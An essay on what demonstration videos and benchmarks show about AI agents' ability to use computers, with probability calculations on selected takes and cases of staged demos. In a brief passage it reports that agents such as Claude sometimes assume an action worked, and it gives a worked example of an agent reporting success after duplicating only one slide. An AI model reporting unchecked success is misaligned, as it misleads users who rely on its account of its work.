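# Demonstrations and benchmarks as evidence of computer-use ability in AI agents

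## Computer-use agents and the claims made for them

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a screen and clicking, typing and taking similar actions. A user types a request, such as to find a flat to rent or fill in a form, and the agent works through the website or program much as a person would. Research on these agents is older than the products. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 papers on them from 2018 to 2024.

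Most people know these agents from demonstrations, which are recorded or live showings of an agent doing a task the presenter chose. Researchers more often cite benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a stated procedure for running and scoring agents. People offer both as evidence that AI agents can now use computers in general, and both can mislead. To judge how far either supports this claim, readers need a clear statement of the claim and some knowledge of what an agent does between the request and the result.

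### One small task, step by step

One task in OSWorld, a benchmark of about 360 short desktop tasks, is ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research institute that reviewed the benchmark task by task, says the agent starts on a Linux machine with a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart of PowerPoint, and the instruction "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

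A computer-use agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model is a neural network that takes in text and images and produces text. It has no screen or mouse of its own, so the harness, which is the software around it, sends it screenshots, carries out its actions and sets its limits. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, first opened computer use to developers, Willison (2024) summed up the arrangement as "You provide the computer" in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*. Anthropic ran the model, and developers had to supply a machine and send screenshots from it.

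The slides job could go as follows under the procedure in *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's current guide for developers. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction. The model returns an action in a fixed format, in this case a left click at the pixel coordinates of the second-to-last slide's thumbnail. If the harness shrank the screenshot before sending it, it must scale the coordinates back up, or the click will land in the wrong place. The harness then moves the pointer there and clicks. Next the model returns a click on the last thumbnail with the shift key held down, which extends the selection to both slides, and requests a new screenshot. If the screenshot shows both thumbnails highlighted, the model opens the Slide menu, picks the duplicate command and requests another screenshot, which shows two new slides. The model replies in plain text that the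 job is done, and the harness stops because the reply contains no further action.

This cycle of screenshot, decision, action and new screenshot is called the agent loop. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the same cycle as perception, reasoning and action. The model sees only still images, which Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* compares to a flipbook, so it can miss a notification that appears and disappears between two screenshots. The loop also doesn't force the model to check the result of each action, and Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. In the slides job, the shift-click might fail to register, and the agent would then duplicate only one slide and report success.

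A trajectory is the full sequence of screens and actions in one run of an agent on one task. The one above is short. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can produce different trajectories, because the model's output is partly random and the screen may look slightly different each time.

The harness also sets a step budget, which limits the number of actions or rounds in a run. Anthropic's sample code stops after ten rounds by default. The budget can change a result a good deal. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reported that the company's model completed 14.9% of OSWorld's tasks, and 22.0% when it had more steps. Other parts of the harness matter too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reported that the model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness and 66% with the standard one on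 ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's harness changed just two settings. A score or a video therefore reflects both the model and the harness, even when the headline names only the model.

### Why work through the screen at all

Most software automation uses none of this. A programmer could write a short script that opens the presentation file, copies the last two slides and saves the result without displaying a window. Or the programmer could call an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that lets one program use another. Both methods are fast and do the same thing every time, but someone has to build the connection beforehand. A script written for one file format won't work on another, and an API includes only the functions its developers chose to make available.

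An agent that works through the screen needs no such preparation, since nearly all software already has an interface for people. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, presents this as the practical attraction for businesses, which would no longer need a dedicated integration for every application. However, each click depends on the model reading an image of the screen correctly.

In practice the distinction is less clear, because Claude typically uses a text editor and a command line alongside the mouse and keyboard, according to Anthropic's guide. An agent with those tools might do the slides job by writing a script, without clicking on a thumbnail. OSWorld would count that as a success because it checks only the final state of the machine.

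### Public releases since 2024

Anthropic released the first computer-use capability in a leading general-purpose model on 22 October 2024, as a public beta for developers. The company called it "at times cumbersome and error-prone" but said it aimed to teach Claude general computer skills, whereas earlier work had built a separate tool for each task.

OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, an agent that worked in its own web browser, for subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) acknowledged that the agent had trouble with complex interfaces, such as those for creating slideshows and managing calendars. The launch demonstrations used easier tasks, and Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) pointed out that people could already do all of them easily without an agent. In July 2025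 OpenAI merged Operator into its chatbot under the name ChatGPT agent. Yu Su, a researcher who builds such systems, described ChatGPT agent in the essay *Computer Use* (2025) as slow, too costly and, above all, unreliable.

By the second half of 2026 the systems were much stronger. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired July 2025 version of OSWorld, in a single run with a limit of 100 steps, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results from August 2026. Because of the repairs, this score can't be compared exactly with the 14.9% of 2024. Still, Epoch AI judged that much of an earlier rise in scores reflected real improvement in using computers, and the same seems true of the later rise.

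OpenAI then made computer use the centrepiece of GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026 as "the world's best computer use model". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, again lists computer use among the improvements. OpenAI also launched personal agents, called Dots, for Pro subscribers in September and extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported that they could now sign in to websites. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes agents that take on ongoing tasks, such as watching several websites for apartments within a budget. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes Meta's agent Muse as their main rival.

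### Three claims in one video

OpenAI promoted Astra with a slogan that Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, quotes in full: "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you. Fast." The videos released with it showed the model formatting a legal document and finding its way around the website of the Texas motor-vehicle office, among other things. Each video shows one run of one task. The slogan is about every task there is. Between the two lie claims that a viewer can easily run together:

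- the single-run claim: the agent did this task once;
- the dependability claim: the agent does this task nearly every time someone asks;
- the generality claim: the agent can do most of the tasks that people do on computers.

Let p(t) be the chance that the agent completes task t on a given attempt. A video shows one attempt at one task. The single-run claim requires only that p(t) be above zero for that task, while the dependability claim requires it to be close to 1. The generality claim requires p(t) to be high for most of the tasks people do.

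The success rate an agent needs depends on the use. Su sets the requirement at about 95% for many jobs where nobody is watching the agent. An apartment search can tolerate more failures than that, because a failed search wastes a few minutes, which is less serious than a payment to the wrong account.

Companies conflate the claims as readily as viewers do. Kim (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and the Fourth Exponential*, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, telling reporters that computer use had become "very accurate, efficient, and reliable". Brockman began his next sentence with "So" and concluded that Astra could do anything a person can do with a computer. But reliability on the tasks OpenAI had tried does not imply competence on others. Brockman may well have had broader test results in mind, but someone who has seen only the video has no such evidence.

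### What general computer-use ability has to include

"General computer-use ability" here means the ability to complete most of the tasks people do on computers, which the generality claim attributes to agents. To do this, an agent has to cope with at least four features of those tasks that a short, tidy recording tends to leave out.

Agents have to handle unfamiliar software, since nobody can train them on every program. Su describes each website or app as its own "micro-world", with its own names for things and its own order of steps. One shop asks for a login before the address and payment, while another offers an account only after payment. Some evidence suggests that skill carries over between programs. Anthropic trained its first computer-use model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and reported surprise at how quickly the skill spread beyond them, though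 it gave no figures. The company's current guide warns that reliability may drop in niche applications. A month after Astra's launch, OpenAI published *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026), which named better use of specialised business software as the company's next goal and a maker of contract software as a partner for training and testing.

The same task can also begin in many ways. The presentation might open with its thumbnail panel hidden, or with a dialog box about recovering a lost file across the middle of the screen. The user might ask for copies of "the final two pages". A person hardly notices these differences, but each one changes the screen image or the instruction the model works from.

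Long tasks are harder than short ones because each additional action is another chance to fail. Suppose an agent gets each action right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single error makes the whole task fail. The agent would then complete a six-action task, the median length in OSWorld, about 94% of the time (0.99⁶), and a 100-action task about 37% of the time. Much real work is at least that long. For example, the 108 workflows in *OSWorld2.0*, a separate 2026 benchmark, take people a median of about 1.6 hours.

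Error recovery changes that arithmetic, because an agent that notices and undoes its wrong clicks can make many mistakes and still finish. OpenAI said that Operator could correct itself and would hand control back to the user when it got stuck. Handing back control is sensible in a product, but as evidence of ability it counts as an uncompleted task.

Sager and colleagues surveyed papers up to 2024 and counted insufficient generalisation and limited planning among the field's main gaps. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but a claim of general ability still needs evidence on both points.

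### When only the single-run claim holds

OpenAI's own results show that an agent that can complete a task may not do so reliably. Its January 2025 report on the model behind Operator gives results for a handful of everyday requests, each attempted ten times. One request was to search the property site Redfin for a Seattle townhouse with at least three bedrooms, two bathrooms and an energy-efficient design, within a set budget. The agent succeeded in three of the ten attempts.

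An honest video could have shown any of those three runs, and the single-run claim would have been true of it, but the dependability claim would have been false. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65% at the 95% confidence level, and even 65% is far from dependable. On the generality claim, the same model completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, where people completed 72.4%. It succeeded in four of ten attempts at formatting text in an online editor, and OpenAI attributed the failures partly to the interface, which had rarely appeared in the model's training.

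Other rows of the table show that reliability on one task does not imply generality either. The agent made a shopping list in the to-do app Todoist in all ten attempts. Its search for a London concert hall succeeded in eight of ten attempts when the request included hints about which parts of the website to use, and in three of ten when it did not. Ten attempts per wording are too few to measure the difference precisely, but a viewer shown one successful search would have no reason to suspect that the wording mattered.

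These figures describe an agent nearly two years old, and its successors would do far better on the same requests. But agents still fall short of the slogan "anything you can do on a computer". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard the institute sets for an employee. This result counts against the slogan because staff normally do these tasks on computers. It does not show that the models handle a screen badly, because the tasks require judgement as well as skill with software.

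## What one successful recording proves

A viewer who watches an agent format a legal document and concludes that agents can now use computers has made an argument, usually without noticing. Written out, it has four premises:

1. The agent succeeded in this run.
2. The run is typical of the agent's runs on this task.
3. The task is typical of the tasks people do on computers.
4. Whatever else a person who did this task could do, the agent can do too.

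If the run succeeded and was typical, the claim that the agent is dependable follows. If the task is also typical, the claim that the agent has general ability roughly follows too, though even a typical task is a small sample. Viewers may also infer general ability by comparing the agent with a person. They may know that formatting a contract is an unusual computer task and still reason that anyone who can do it can send an email. Showing that the task is unusual doesn't refute this comparison, which needs its own test.

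A recording can most readily establish that the agent succeeded, though even that takes some checking. In the slides job, a viewer who didn't count might miss that the agent had duplicated only one slide. Someone off camera may also have helped. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that most successful AI deployments have a person somewhere in the loop. The calculations below assume that the result was correct and that the agent worked without help.

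### One good take out of twenty

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − p, and it fails k attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that a presenter who films k attempts gets at least one good take is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers report the same quantity under the name pass@k when they want to know what an agent can do given several tries.

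Suppose one agent completes a task in 10% of attempts and another completes it in 90%. A company films 20 attempts by each and publishes a successful one if it gets one. The weaker agent succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. The stronger agent almost certainly does, because its chance of failing all 20 times is 0.1²⁰.

A viewer who doesn't know which agent is in the video can weigh the evidence using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the video is with the stronger agent than with the weaker one. Here the ratio is 1 divided by 0.88, or about 1.14. Under Bayes' rule, the viewer multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio. If they began at even odds, the probability that the stronger agent is in the video rises only from 50% to about 53%.

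Suppose instead that the company had announced a single attempt beforehand and promised to show it whatever happened. A success would then have probability 0.9 with the stronger agent and 0.1 with the weaker one. The ratio is 9 to 1, so the viewer ends up 90% confident that the agent is the stronger one, even though the two videos could be identical.

| Attempts filmed | Chance of a good take, 10% agent | Chance of a good take, 90% agent | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the 90% agent, from even odds |
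|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 5.2 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.41 | almost 1 | 2.4 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.65 | almost 1 | 1.5 | 61% |
| 20 | 0.88 | almost 1 | 1.14 | 53% |

A few retakes are enough to remove most of a recording's value as evidence. The viewer usually doesn't know k, the number of attempts, and has to average over the possible values. If one attempt and 20 attempts seem equally likely, the likelihood ratio is about 1.9 to 1 and the viewer ends at 66%.

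The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false. If a pop-up in the same place stops the agent every time, the twentieth attempt will go no better than the first. In the extreme case, where an agent either always succeeds at a task or always fails, retakes don't help the presenter, and a successful recording is equally strong evidence however many attempts were made.

The 20 attempts contain plenty of information, but it is lost when the company leaves out results. If the company had published all 20 results, and 18 were successes, the evidence would favour the stronger agent by 9¹⁶ to 1, or more than a quadrillion to one.

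*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, illustrates the same problem with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and then says that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. If the speaker had chosen those three flips before tossing, the report favours the heads-heavy coin by 8 to 1. If the speaker's rule was to name every flip that came up heads, then the other seven were tails, and the same report favours the tails-heavy coin by 16 to 1. The listener therefore needs to consider how the speaker chose what to report. Similarly, a viewer of a demonstration needs to consider how the company decided what to publish, which the footage doesn't show.

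Selection can even help the person judging the results, but under conditions that most computer tasks don't meet. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) compares an evaluator who sees one random result with one who sees the best of k results. If results are matters of degree and follow a bell curve around the true quality, the best of k is more informative to an evaluator who knows k and adjusts for it, because the best of, say, 20 draws varies less than a single draw. If the scatter is exponential, which has a thicker upper tail, selection hurts the evaluator. A video of an agent's highest score in a game might fit the favourable case. But most computer tasks are either done or not done, and *Persuasion bias in science* (2017), by the same three economists, shows in a two-outcome illustration that selective reporting hurts the evaluator when acceptance requires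 a large enough expected benefit to be justified.

Many people don't adjust for how the information they see was selected. In the experiments reported in *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke found that a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them and took its average as the average of the whole. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game where players learned from other people's outcomes. Neither study involved AI, but a viewer who treats one published recording as an agent's usual performance makes the same mistake.

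### A task the presenter chose

An honest presenter can cure the problem of retakes by announcing one live attempt. That leaves the choice of task untouched.

Suppose an agent always succeeds on some computer tasks and always fails on the rest, and a viewer thinks it equally likely that the agent can handle 30% of tasks or 90%. The presenter knows some tasks that work and records one of them. The presenter would have a successful video to show in either case, so the video has probability 1 under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 to 1, and the viewer should still consider them equally likely. Showing the task live or running it a hundred times in a row would not change those odds either.

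The philosopher Elliott Sober analyses a case with the same structure, in which someone fishes a lake with a net whose holes let small fish through. Every fish in the catch is large, but this would happen whether all the fish in the lake were large or only half of them, provided there were enough large ones to fill the net. The fisher therefore can't tell from the catch which is true.

If a stranger draws the task at random from everything people do on computers, an agent that can do 90% of those tasks succeeds with probability 0.9, and one that can do 30% succeeds with probability 0.3. A success therefore favours the broader agent by 3 to 1, which takes a viewer from even odds to 75%. Ten successes on ten tasks drawn this way would favour it by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. A presenter who doesn't know in advance which tasks work can still undo this by trying several and publishing only a success.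 The 30% agent will complete at least one of ten random tasks with probability 0.97, so a success published this way is nearly worthless as evidence of breadth.

A presenter can select both the task and the run, and each kind of selection needs its own remedy. If an outsider names the task, the presenter can still film 20 attempts at it and choose which one to show.

The 1 to 1 result assumes that the same video would have appeared whichever agent the company had, which the presenter's defenders can fairly question. A company with a broader agent can probably find something more impressive to show, and has good reason to show it. If so, a striking task is some evidence of breadth, while a launch demonstration made of errands that people already find easy, which is how Axios described Operator's, should lower a viewer's estimate a little. The size of the effect depends on what the company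 was trying to advertise. A legal document, for example, may appear in a video because lawyers are good customers. The viewer also has to know which tasks are hard for an agent, and people tend to judge that by what is hard for them.

### From human skill to machine skill

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the capacity someone has, from performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. Someone can perform well without competence, or perform badly despite having it. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who lacks the knowledge but passes a test by cheating, and a student who has the knowledge but fails out of anxiety. A script that replays recorded clicks is like the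 cheating student. An agent whose harness scales its click coordinates wrongly is more like the anxious student, because it may pick the right button and still miss it.

Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, uses "competence" more broadly, for what a performer can do across a range of related tasks. People are good at estimating each other's competence. A traveller who gets clear directions from a stranger may also ask that stranger how to pay for the bus. If an employee sends a shopper looking for electrical fittings to the garden tools, the shopper will ask a different employee the next question. Both people infer a much larger set of abilities from one performance, and they are usually right because human abilities tend to come in familiar combinations.

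Brooks argued that when a machine performs a task, observers wrongly assume it has the related abilities a person would have. A person who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say what shape a Frisbee is, whether it is edible and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the same caption but couldn't answer any of those questions.

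The example is out of date, because the models inside current agents can answer all of those questions. Brooks's description of AI competence as very narrow also doesn't fit a system that completes most of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified. In the later essay on three laws, Brooks still called observers' estimates of general competence "wildly overinflated", without measuring them. The argument about observers still applies. They assume that a system that can do one task also has the other abilities they would expect of a person who can do it, and experimenters have since tested this claim.

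Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school mathematics problems. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and how hard people found a problem was unrelated to whether the model solved it. The researchers then paid 911 participants to predict the model's answers and 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Participants expected the model to do worse on problems that people find harder, though their predictions fell about half as steeply as those for a person. They also raised their estimates more after seeing a success on a problem that people find hard, which would have been sensible for a person but was a mistake for this model.

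Experience didn't fully correct the habit. In a second experiment, the AI got 66% right on each of two sets of problems, while people scored 78% on the easy set and 23% on the hard one, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard set. After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of participants who had worked with a humanlike version of the AI chose it for both sets, compared with 15% of those who had worked with a version the researchers presented as a black box. People who see a company's agent do an expert's job may likewise assume it can do the clerical work around that job.

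People don't always generalise from one answer to another, however. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people predicting one answer from a language model after seeing another. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the first answer didn't change people's prediction at all. Even so, where mistakes had serious consequences, short interactions left people overconfident about the largest models. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after they had seen evidence to the contrary. By contrast, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports that people's reliance on an AI did not differ significantly according to whether its errors fell on easy or hard tasks. Overall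 the evidence favours Brooks's account of how people reason, though much of it comes from quiz questions and older models, and the effect on someone watching a screen recording could be larger or smaller.

The best reply to Brooks is that he is right about observers but wrong about machines. If an AI system's abilities rise and fall together, success at one task predicts success at others, and the human habit of generalizing from one success is less foolish than it looks. There is good evidence that they do. Epoch AI compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For pairs from different categories, the median was still 0.68. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single number per model came close to reproducing that model's scores on 39 benchmarks.

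Others have found the same pattern with principal component analysis, a method that finds the single weighted mix of scores that captures the most difference between models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that this mix accounted for 90% of the variance among models released from 2019 to 2025. That result is less surprising over such a long period, since newer models are better at nearly everything. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) largely avoids this problem because it used a snapshot of frontier models, and the mix still accounted for 79.4% of the variance.

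Brooks's picture of machine skills as isolated islands is therefore out of date, but the correlations between benchmarks give the viewer's argument only limited support. They are correlations between scores averaged over many questions, whereas a video shows one success that the presenter picked. They also show how models compare with each other, not how well any of them performs. The best model on two tests could score 95% on one and 20% on the other, even if the scores were perfectly correlated across models. A viewer who learns that an agent leads the field at formatting documents has reason to think it also leads at booking travel, but it may still fail too often to be trusted with bookings.

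Even a high average can hide the weak spots a user will meet. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) compares an AI's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, joined by planks that sag more the longer they are. Someone crossing the bridge spends most of the walk on the longest planks and can't see where they begin. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes such gaps to abilities that people have and current models lack, such as monitoring their own thinking, and concludes that human intuitions about how AI behaviour carries over from task to task are "dramatically off the mark". If that is right, viewers who judge an agent as they would a person will tend to be wrong about the very tasks they would never think to check, because any person could do them.

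Judging an agent as if it were a person also leads people to underestimate it, and clips of agents failing at trivial tasks are shared as widely as the impressive ones. A single failure is as poor a guide to competence as a single success, for much the same reasons. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was mostly accurate. Some parents saw mistakes a reasonable person might make, and others saw bizarre ones. Raters had judged the two sets equally useless, but only 39% of the parents who saw the bizarre answers chose a link to the chatbot afterwards, compared with 49% of the others.

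### What luck cannot explain

If a recording shows an AI agent genuinely completing a task, that one success disproves the claim that no AI agent can do it, regardless of whether the run was typical or who picked the task. This makes recordings easier to defend than their critics usually admit. Brooks quotes the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible. The rule holds partly because a single example is enough to disprove a claim of impossibility.

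One successful recording is strong evidence against a fluke, if a fluke means a success rate of one in a million. An agent would have about that rate on a six-action task if it chose the right action only one time in ten and couldn't recover from an error. In 20 attempts, its probability of producing a successful recording would be about 0.00002, compared with 0.88 for the 10% agent from the earlier example. A successful recording is therefore about 44,000 times more likely with the 10% agent. Even a viewer who initially thought the fluke a thousand times more likely would end up favouring the 10% agent by about 44 to 1.

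A successful video chosen from 20 attempts barely helps distinguish an agent that succeeds 10% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time, but it is very good evidence for distinguishing the 10% agent from one that succeeds once in a million attempts. The one-in-a-million agent would need about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of one success, which would take 13 years on a single machine at ten minutes per attempt. A company with a thousand machines could do this in five days, so the video doesn't completely rule out a fluke, but few marketing departments would make that much effort for one video.

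The defence works only for tasks in which very few of the possible sequences of actions lead to success, whether or not people find those tasks difficult. An agent that clicks at random will sometimes dismiss a pop-up, because that may take only one click. It will almost never fill in a long form correctly, though a person would find the task merely dull.

*Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) argues that a convincing case for something false is often hard to produce with ordinary resources, so a convincing case is still some evidence for its claim. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore any evidence one dislikes. A viewer who dismissed every demonstration as cherry-picked would not have noticed when agents became able to operate a mouse.

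A recorded success can also have explanations other than luck. A script that replays a recorded solution succeeds every time, as does an agent with a helper off camera. An agent trained on that exact task could also succeed, yet fail if the task were reworded. Whether the recording proves that the agent can do the task at all therefore depends on how the company made it, which viewers can seldom check from the footage.

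How useful the proof is depends on who needs it. A researcher who doubted that an agent could do the task now knows that it can, and can start working on reliability. A manager deciding whether to let an agent pay invoices needs to know whether it succeeds 10% or 99% of the time, which the video can't show because an agent with either success rate could have produced it.

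## How public demonstrations are selected, staged and helped

A presenter can mislead an audience without saying anything false. Staging practices range from picking a task the agent is good at, which is ordinary salesmanship, to secretly paying people to do the agent's work, which can be fraud. Between these, in roughly increasing order of dishonesty, are retakes, a carefully prepared machine, edited footage and prompts the audience never sees. The innocent practices can weaken the evidence as much as the dishonest ones. An honest choice of task can leave viewers knowing nothing about the agent's range, while a company that speeds up a video and discloses it hides almost nothing.

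### Choosing the task and the take

One of the clearest examples of a chosen task comes from SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970. A user typed instructions in English, and the program moved blocks around in a simulated world. In the dialogue that made it famous, SHRDLU works out which block "it" refers to, answers questions about its earlier moves and gives reasons for them.

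Winograd (1991), in *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, said that he had worked through the SHRDLU dialogue "very carefully", line by line. The program would probably handle a new question if it was close to one in the dialogue. But Winograd did not try to make SHRDLU usable by a stranger who wanted to move blocks around, because "pressure was for something you could demo". Readers saw only the prepared lines, on which SHRDLU was almost certain to succeed. Its chance of success fell as questions became less similar to those lines.

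Dave McDonald, a former student of Winograd's, remembers the program more kindly. In recollections on the hobby page *SHRDLU resurrection*, he calls the version rebuilt around 1972 "utterly robust" and says that the original never broke. Both accounts can be true, since a program can run without crashing and still fail on questions its author hadn't prepared for. McDonald also recalls that Winograd, rushing to prepare for the thesis defence, patched the running program and never copied the changes into the source code. The exact system from the defence survived only as a stored copy, which gradually stopped working as the operating system changed.

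The start-up Cognition also chose the tasks it showed when it launched Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer, in March 2024. Devin is a coding agent with its own command line, editor and browser, and the launch videos showed it finishing jobs, including one from the freelancing site Upwork. Cognition also reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems it tried from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. Earlier systems had scored far lower, but Devin still failed on about six in seven of the problems.

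In an outside trial, Devin's success rate was much closer to its benchmark score of 13.86% than to what the videos suggested. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), of the research company Answer.AI, report giving Devin 20 tasks of their own and counting 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. An early success, copying data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet, had encouraged them, but they found no pattern that would let them predict which later tasks would work. Three successes in 20 are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 38% on similar tasks, so the close match with the benchmark is partly luck. Still, anyone deciding whether to buy Devin would have learned more from the benchmark score than from the videos.

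Retakes are harder to document, because presenters don't normally publish failed runs, but Anthropic described some in its October 2024 account of developing computer use. The company said that Claude had accidentally stopped a long screen recording while the launch demonstrations were being filmed, and that all the footage was lost. In another take, Claude broke off a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Viewers don't know how many takes there were, so they can't tell how much a published success shows about Claude's ability.

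### Preparing the machine and cutting the film

Somebody sets up the starting state of every demonstration. In the slides task, the presentation is already open, but a real user might first have to find the file or sign in to the account that holds it.

Preparing a demonstration can take longer than the task itself. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers first spent about eight person-hours and $50 in model charges setting up a virtual Mac with broad permissions, a logging system, and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. They also rehearsed twice to find faults in the harness. The agent then built the app and submitted it for review in about 45 minutes.

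A film of those 45 minutes would contain no trickery, but a small business would first need a working day of setup to get the same result. Kapoor and colleagues disclosed all of this. Preparing a machine is reasonable, but it misleads viewers when it removes a difficulty they assume the agent overcame, such as a login page or a leftover dialog box.

Editing raises a similar problem. OpenAI says in a footnote to its Astra launch announcement that the clips are "edited excerpts" and that the times it gives are the elapsed times of the demonstration runs. Some editing is unavoidable because few people would watch a long run from start to finish. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra needed roughly 40 minutes for each of the long workflows in OSWorld 2.0. Reporting the elapsed time prevents most of the harm from speeding up footage.

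However, an excerpt can leave out a wrong click or a long detour, and the footnote doesn't give the number of attempts. OpenAI attached the footnote to its promise that Astra can do many time-consuming tasks "faster than you can". Times from chosen runs are weak support for that promise, because an agent takes longer when it gets lost, and a presenter is unlikely to choose a run where that happened.

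### Prompts and people out of sight

In Google's video *Hands-on with Gemini* (2023), a person draws and makes hand gestures in front of a camera, and the model seems to watch and answer aloud in real time. Gemini was a general AI model, not a computer-use agent. Google noted below the video that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. It later told Bloomberg that it had used still frames from the footage and typed prompts that viewers didn't see.

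Google's developer post *How it's Made* (2023) shows how much the prompts helped Gemini. In the video, a person silently makes the gestures of rock, paper, scissors, and Gemini appears to recognise the game without being asked. In the actual exchange, Google's staff gave the model pictures of the hand positions, asked what the person was doing and added the hint that it was a game. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, replied to critics that the prompts and outputs were real, though shortened, and that the team had made the video to inspire developers.

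That defence is accurate in that Gemini did name the game. But viewers thought it had solved the harder problem of noticing, in moving footage, that a game was being played. A prompt can help a computer-use agent just as much by naming the menu to open. Hints about the website apparently gave Operator similar help in its search for a London concert hall.

The shopping app Nate, founded around 2018, promised something very close to a computer-use agent. Once a customer found a pair of sneakers on a retail website and tapped a single time, the app would select the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the purchase. In 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced the indictment of the company's founder, Albert Saniger, on charges of securities fraud and wire fraud (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, 2025).

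Prosecutors allege that Saniger told investors the app was fully automated except for certain "edge cases", and that he raised more than $40 million partly through such statements. They say its automation rate was "effectively zero percent", that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed purchases by hand, and that the company also used simple bots from late 2021. These are allegations from April 2025, not court findings. The Securities and Exchange Commission has also filed a civil action.

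If the allegations are true, most of the usual precautions would have failed. An investor could have chosen the shop and the shoes, repeated the test fifty times and opened every parcel, and the app would still have passed because human workers could make the purchases. The investor needed a record of whether a person or the software carried out each step. According to the indictment, Nate had one, a dashboard showing the automation rate, but Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret.

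Hidden human labour is unlikely to explain the performance of models such as Claude and Astra, because developers can have these models operate their own computers and can follow each action. It is harder to rule out for a product that nobody outside the company can use yet.

### Showings that leave less room for selection

Presenters who want people to believe them can give up some control by streaming a run live, letting outsiders set the tasks or publishing full logs. Each of these measures removes some distortions but leaves others.

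| Distortion | Unedited livestream, announced beforehand | Tasks set by outsiders | Full logs of every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | remains | removed | remains |
| Choice of take | removed | remains | removed |
| Prepared starting state | remains | reduced | reduced |
| Cuts and speed-up | removed | remains | removed |
| Undisclosed prompting | reduced | remains | removed |
| Hidden human work | remains | remains | removed, if the logs are genuine |

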